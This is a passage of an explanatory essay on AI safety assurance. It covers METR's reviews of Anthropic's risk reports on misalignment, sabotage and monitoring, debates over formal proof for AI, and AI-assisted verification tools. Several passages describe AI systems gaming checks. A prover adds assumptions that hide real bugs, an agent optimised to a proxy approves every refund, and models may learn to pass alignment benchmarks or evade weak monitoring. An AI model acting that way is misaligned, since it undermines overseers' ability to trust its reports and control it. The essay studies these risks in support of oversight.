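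Crossing a threshold needs to have a consequence, so the shop's case should name the person who can withdraw a claim and the fallback that applies meanwhile, such as staff approval for every refund. The National Academies' functional safety steps include monitoring for degradation and documenting all changes, even maintenance.

### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

Outsiders have tested one large argument of this type, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July 2026, including an unreleased one called Model 2. The section on misalignment makes eight main claims. Anthropic considers strong covert capabilities unlikely, and severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment very unlikely. But if such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm. The low overall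 risk therefore depends heavily on the models being well behaved or not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm.

In October 2026 Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed that section for the evaluation organisation METR and agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version gave them the impression that monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

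METR thus accepted the conclusion while rejecting much of the argument, which affects how long the conclusion holds. A tested safeguard may still work with the next model, but limited capability is no longer a reason to accept the conclusion once a more capable model arrives. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after the date the report covers. Anthropic lists a sudden change in capabilities or propensities among the limitations of its case.

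The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. METR had much more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public cannot check most of the reasons. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

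Earlier reviews show how quickly such arguments become outdated. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low and tried to make the argument last longer by extending it to future models within a stated scope. By August 2026, the rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low", according to a security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The post also describes an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier that Anthropic had not noticed. Anthropic retroactively changed its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, which had been wrong from the start because the safeguard behind it was not fully working.

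The text of a safety case also needs version control. When Anthropic revised its report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR (2026) wrote a separate review for each version and promised an update if later changes affected its opinion.

### Paperwork and delay

The best argument for standards is that many failures can be prevented without new science. Casper and Mindermann point out that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Anthropic's security tests are an example, since a signed check of the network would probably have prevented the break-ins.

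Getting a safety case signed can also become its only purpose. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that it had missed the key dangers, largely because everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. The inquiry also found that the case had left about 40% of the hazards open. An AI company that writes its own safety case, chooses its reviewer and decides what the public may read faces the same temptation to assume its system is safe and treat the case as a formality.

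Standards also arrive late. ISO/IEC published TR 5469 seven months after its planned date of June 2023, and its successor is taking years, while developers replace their models within months. Delay does the most harm to documents that prescribe particular tests or thresholds. The requirement for a baseline and an analysis of every change has remained useful, and it would have applied to the refund agent from its first day.

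Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught the model to do well on them. This is a serious problem for claims about a model's intentions, and METR's reviews support this concern. The claim about the limit check is easier to verify, because an auditor can test it against the payment records in an afternoon.

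An auditor can also check whether anyone uses a safety case to make decisions by picking a recent change and asking which evidence the operator withdrew because of it. If the agent has had three new models in a year and no evidence has ever expired, probably nobody is using the case that way.

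## How strong a guarantee can formal proof give?

An analyst can prove that the refund agent never exceeds its limit without approval, if a few assumptions about its surroundings are true. Some researchers want to extend this kind of guarantee to far more powerful AI and to harm in the physical world. Sceptics expect proof to remain a tool for checking software.

### The case for provably safe AI

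Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly every task. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so an AI that nobody understands or trusts could propose an action with a proof that the action is safe, and a small trusted program could check the proof before the AI acts.

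One proposal is to build proof checks into hardware. Computer chips would run only proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. DNA synthesisers and drones would also need a proof of safety before they operated. In the proposed system, a terrorist group that used AI to design and spread a virus would fail at several points.

Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect anyone to prove much about today's language models because they consider the models' inner workings too messy. In their plan, neural networks help discover algorithms and write code and proofs, but the program that finally runs is generally not a neural network.

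*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of methods with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how anything the AI might do would affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. The paper ranks ways of building each part by how much safety they would give if they worked.

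| Part | Scale | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0 to 5 | Trained black-box simulator (1) | Cause-and-effect model that experts have fully audited (3) |
| Safety specification | 0 to 7 | Rules in plain language, interpreted by a black-box AI (2) | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety properties (6) |
| Verifier | 0 to 10 | Standard set of tests (2) | Sound upper limit on the probability of failure (9) |

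The approval proof for the refund agent already has this form. Its world model describes the database, the payment service and the staff, its specification is a formula about approvals and payments, and its verifier is a program that searches every path. The analyst assumed the language model could return any text. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people similarly, by listing things they might do and checking that the specification holds for each, because an accurate and readable model of human behaviour may be impossible.

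World models can be wrong, and the paper includes a simple formula for this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, an AI that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the error rate per step, ε, is 0.001, the chance of completing 1,000 independent steps without an error is only about 37%. Raising that chance to 99% would require an ε of about one in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing that ε is this low would take about 300,000 independent test steps without an error. Even if the proof is perfect, the final probability depends on testing because ε is estimated from tests.

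### What became of ARIA's programme

The best-funded attempt at this approach is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in 2024 under Dalrymple's leadership. It aimed to show that advanced AI with mathematical guarantees could be useful in areas such as energy, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

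In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary skills. The £18 million set aside for the training went to software tools for modelling and proof. ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity.

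The web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme gives its total budget as £59 million. The programme ends in 2027. Nora Ammann now directs it, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 asked for the most ambitious security-critical systems that teams could verify today, and also offered money to teams that would attack them. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

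ARIA has thus moved towards software, where even the sceptics expect proof to work. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the lack of international agreement, so it is little evidence of whether the original method would have worked.

### The sceptics' case

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. It showed that certain faults in the code would not cause a failure, but it did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

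Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the necessary world models or measure their starting conditions. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, someone would have to predict its effects on the human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In Dickson's view, AI will speed up proving long before it solves these modelling problems, and AGI would arrive too late to help with threats that already exist.

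One reader objected that building a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens does not require simulating a body. This is one of Dalrymple and colleagues' own examples, and it is much easier than what Dickson describes, but a machine that checks a list of known pathogens offers no protection against a new virus. Tegmark and Omohundro also wrote of design systems that would produce only molecules "provably safe for humans", and Dickson's objection to that seems right.

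In the discussion of Dickson's post, Omohundro replied that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones so that proofs are possible. The aim was to protect software, hardware and cryptography against attacks by AI. Another commenter agreed that this could work for a program's own behaviour but saw no way to prove that a program is harmless to everything else. The program's ordinary-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet, and the proof would have to cover that server too. The refund agent has the same problem on a small scale. An analyst can prove that its replies go only to the address on the order, but can't rule out that one of them will crash a customer's mail program.

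Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the complaint that the world is too complex to model. They answer that an AI that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would itself need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This is only partly convincing, because a safety proof has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works. Experts also can't audit a model of the world hidden in a neural network's weights. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that an explicit world model at least lets people see them. That is an advantage, since Anthropic's security tests went wrong because nobody had checked an assumption about the network.

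Dickson's last objection, made in 2024, was that a user who received a proof about a chatbot could not know whether the proof described the chatbot they were using. Proofs of inference and attestation now partly solve this problem for software, but someone still has to inspect a physical machine's wiring.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to develop verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. One reason is that a verified system that does less than a general model will lose customers to it.

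Other critics point to theoretical limits. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that under strict definitions a system can't be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that when a system checks the meaning of its own output, even simple forms of the task are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Such results rule out a perfect general guarantee, but they don't affect the limit check, which never has to judge whether a claim is true.

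### Proofs for the software around the model

Casper and Mindermann take a position between the two camps. They see no way yet to get strong assurances about frontier models, but they think proofs about AI-written code, scaffolds and containment could one day give assurance like that for jet engines. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, sit on the steering committee of Casper and Mindermann's report, so evidently not all supporters of the ambitious programme think it is ready for use.

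There is good evidence that formally verified software can withstand real attackers. In HACMS, a US defence research programme, engineers used verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system. Ammann reports that these components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carries people. The proofs took enormous human effort, which is why so few systems have them.

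For an agent, the most useful proofs of this kind cover which actions its scaffold allows and which data can reach those actions. Such proofs would have ruled out some of the failures in Anthropic's security tests if they had included the network, though they would not have made the models behave less recklessly.

### Can the model itself be verified?

Programs that verify neural networks work with the network's arithmetic. They take a range of possible inputs and calculate what range of outputs could follow. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs x and y between 0 and 1 and computes

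h₁ = max(0, x − y), h₂ = max(0, y − x), output = h₁ + h₂.

h₁ and h₂ can each be as large as 1, so a quick calculation that treats them separately gives an upper bound of 2 on the output. In fact the output never exceeds 1, because h₁ and h₂ can't both be positive. To prove this, the verifier splits the problem into the cases x ≥ y and x < y. Each unit of the form max(0, …) can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers therefore combine quick bounds with as few splits as possible.

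*Reluplex*, a 2017 paper by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, mainly tested networks with 300 ReLU units from an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. The verifier proved, for example, that when an approaching aircraft is far away and much slower than the drone, the network's score for "clear of conflict" always stays on the correct side of a fixed threshold. The annual competition for neural-network verifiers has since included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The property checked for such classifiers is usually that small changes to the pixels of one particular picture do not change its label.

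Llama 4 Maverick has about 400 billion parameters, roughly 2,900 times as many as that classifier. The lack of a formal specification may be a bigger obstacle than size. A shop needs to know that the model judges complaints correctly, but nobody has written that requirement as a condition on the network's inputs and outputs. A proof that a small numerical change leaves the answer to one email unchanged is of little use to the shop.

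Neural networks that control machines are better suited to formal proof, because engineers have equations for how the machine moves. One method uses a certificate such as a Lyapunov function, a function V that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. If a controller halves the distance x to its target at each step, then V(x) = x² falls to a quarter of its previous value each time, which proves that the machine approaches the target. For complicated systems, an AI can search for V and a simple program can check it. Ammann's plan includes tools for such certificates.

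If no equations exist, an agent would have to learn a world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that a program can analyse formally, and cites research in which the learned model's error could be measured. Measuring this error would give ε a numerical value, at least in situations the agent had experienced.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose instead to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Casper and Mindermann mention early research that does this for some learned algorithms. Doing it for a network's judgement of a broken lamp would be a much bigger step, and the resulting program might be as hard to understand as the network.

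### Can requirements be stated formally?

Many useful requirements are easy to formalise, such as Tegmark and Omohundro's example that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. "Never give harmful advice" is much harder to formalise. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the person and the world, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but that would mean extracting the AI's beliefs from a black box.

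Engineers often replace a vague requirement with a measurable one. For example, the shop could count a refund decision as correct if the customer doesn't complain. This works reasonably well until someone optimises the agent to meet this measure, and it then approves every refund. Engineers can instead learn the requirement from examples of human choices, but several sets of preferences usually fit the same choices, even with unlimited data.

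Dalrymple and colleagues describe two ways to make a specification easier to write. It can be stricter than necessary, like a rule that blocks every unusual payment. Engineers can also specify the behaviour of the whole system when they can't specify a part. For a self-driving car, a rule against hitting anything is much easier to state than a definition of a pedestrian in an image. The approval requirement works the same way, because it applies to payments without defining the model's judgement.

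Even when a requirement is clear, someone has to translate it into a formal language, and the translation can change its meaning. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark in which language models translated plain-language descriptions into PDDL, a language for planning problems that lists objects, starting facts and goals. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations kept the original meaning. The lower figure matches GPT-4o's result in *Planetarium*, a 2024 benchmark paper. In that paper, 96.1% of the model's translations were grammatically valid, so a grammar check would have passed most of the wrong ones. GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026, so these figures are more useful as a warning about unchecked translations than as an estimate of the current error rate.

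Newer models do well on the related task of writing formal annotations for existing programs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system in *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) produced annotations that a verifier could fully prove for 209 of 251 C programs. The rival system AutoSpec managed 219 with the same model. In 120 Java cases, the paper's system succeeded in 112 with Sonnet 4.6 and in 103 with the much older GPT-3.5. These scores measure whether the annotations agree with the code and with properties that the benchmark supplied, not how well a model can turn a shop's refund policy into a formula.

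### Proof is getting cheaper

Sun and colleagues' main result is BMC-Agent, which uses language models to operate a bounded model checker. The checker searches for every possible violation within a fixed number of steps. It has to examine large programs one function at a time, which requires stating what can be assumed about each function.

In one example, a function reads four bytes of memory without checking that they are there. BMC-Agent first assumes only that the address is not empty. The checker finds a case where the address is valid but fewer than four bytes follow. No caller in the program would cause this, so the agent strengthens the assumption to "four readable bytes", and the checker proves the function safe. It must then check that each caller supplies four bytes.

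| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 29 Linux driver tasks, each with a reachable error | BMC-Agent reached 18, the same checker alone 10 |
| VibeOS, an operating system written largely by AI, 600 functions | 43 reports, 21 of them real bugs |
| Linux | 42 fixes proposed, 14 accepted by 23 November 2026 |
| Eleven other open-source projects | 68 defects, confirmed by the researchers' own review |

On VibeOS, each function took about 85 seconds and cost an estimated 15 cents. The researchers had cost records for only 43% of the AI calls and extrapolated the rest. At that price, checking 200 functions in the refund agent's scaffold would cost about 30 dollars. Specula, an agent that writes TLA+ models, has similarly made it affordable to look for faults in the order of events.

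A clean result from BMC-Agent is weaker than the proofs for seL4. It means the checker found no violation within the chosen number of steps and under the assumptions the agent inferred. The researchers report many such results for heavily tested libraries, including parts of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic.

AI systems have gone further in mathematics. In the discussion of Dickson's post, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), a Live Science report. It is now hard to argue that finding proofs will remain the bottleneck.

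### Was it the right statement?

OpenAI's proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. It does not cover the case without such a force. Buckmaster and Alpöge settled that case in November with a heavily AI-assisted proof, which Tao (2026) discusses in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. A proof checker can confirm both proofs, but a person has to read the theorems to see that they cover different cases.

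The specification for a shop's software may be a week old, and perhaps only one person has read it, whereas mathematicians had spent decades agreeing on what the Navier–Stokes problem was. If the specification gives a refund limit of 200 euros as 20,000, meaning cents, but the payment software counts in euros, an AI can prove within seconds that the system respects the limit. The proof would be valid, but the agent could still refund 300 euros without approval.

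Using AI for formal proof adds a risk, because the AI may change the statement being proved to make the proof succeed. For example, BMC-Agent can remove any counterexample by adding an assumption that excludes it. This is legitimate if the program's callers already guarantee the assumption, but otherwise it hides a real bug. A separate check tests each new assumption against the callers. On VibeOS, it rejected 95 assumptions in 611 rounds of revision.

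Formal verification misses some faults because nobody stated the requirement they violate. In VibeOS, a function for playing sound reports success even if part of the sound failed to play. FM-Agent, which relies on a language model's reasoning, found this and five similar faults. BMC-Agent confirmed none of the six. In a payment service, the same kind of fault could leave a customer without a refund that the shop's records show as paid.

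As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend more and more on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI help by writing rival specifications and searching for cases in which they disagree. For the refund agent, this search would find the three 150-euro refunds on one order, which a limit per payment allows but a limit per order forbids. The shop's owner can decide which limit is right without reading formal logic.
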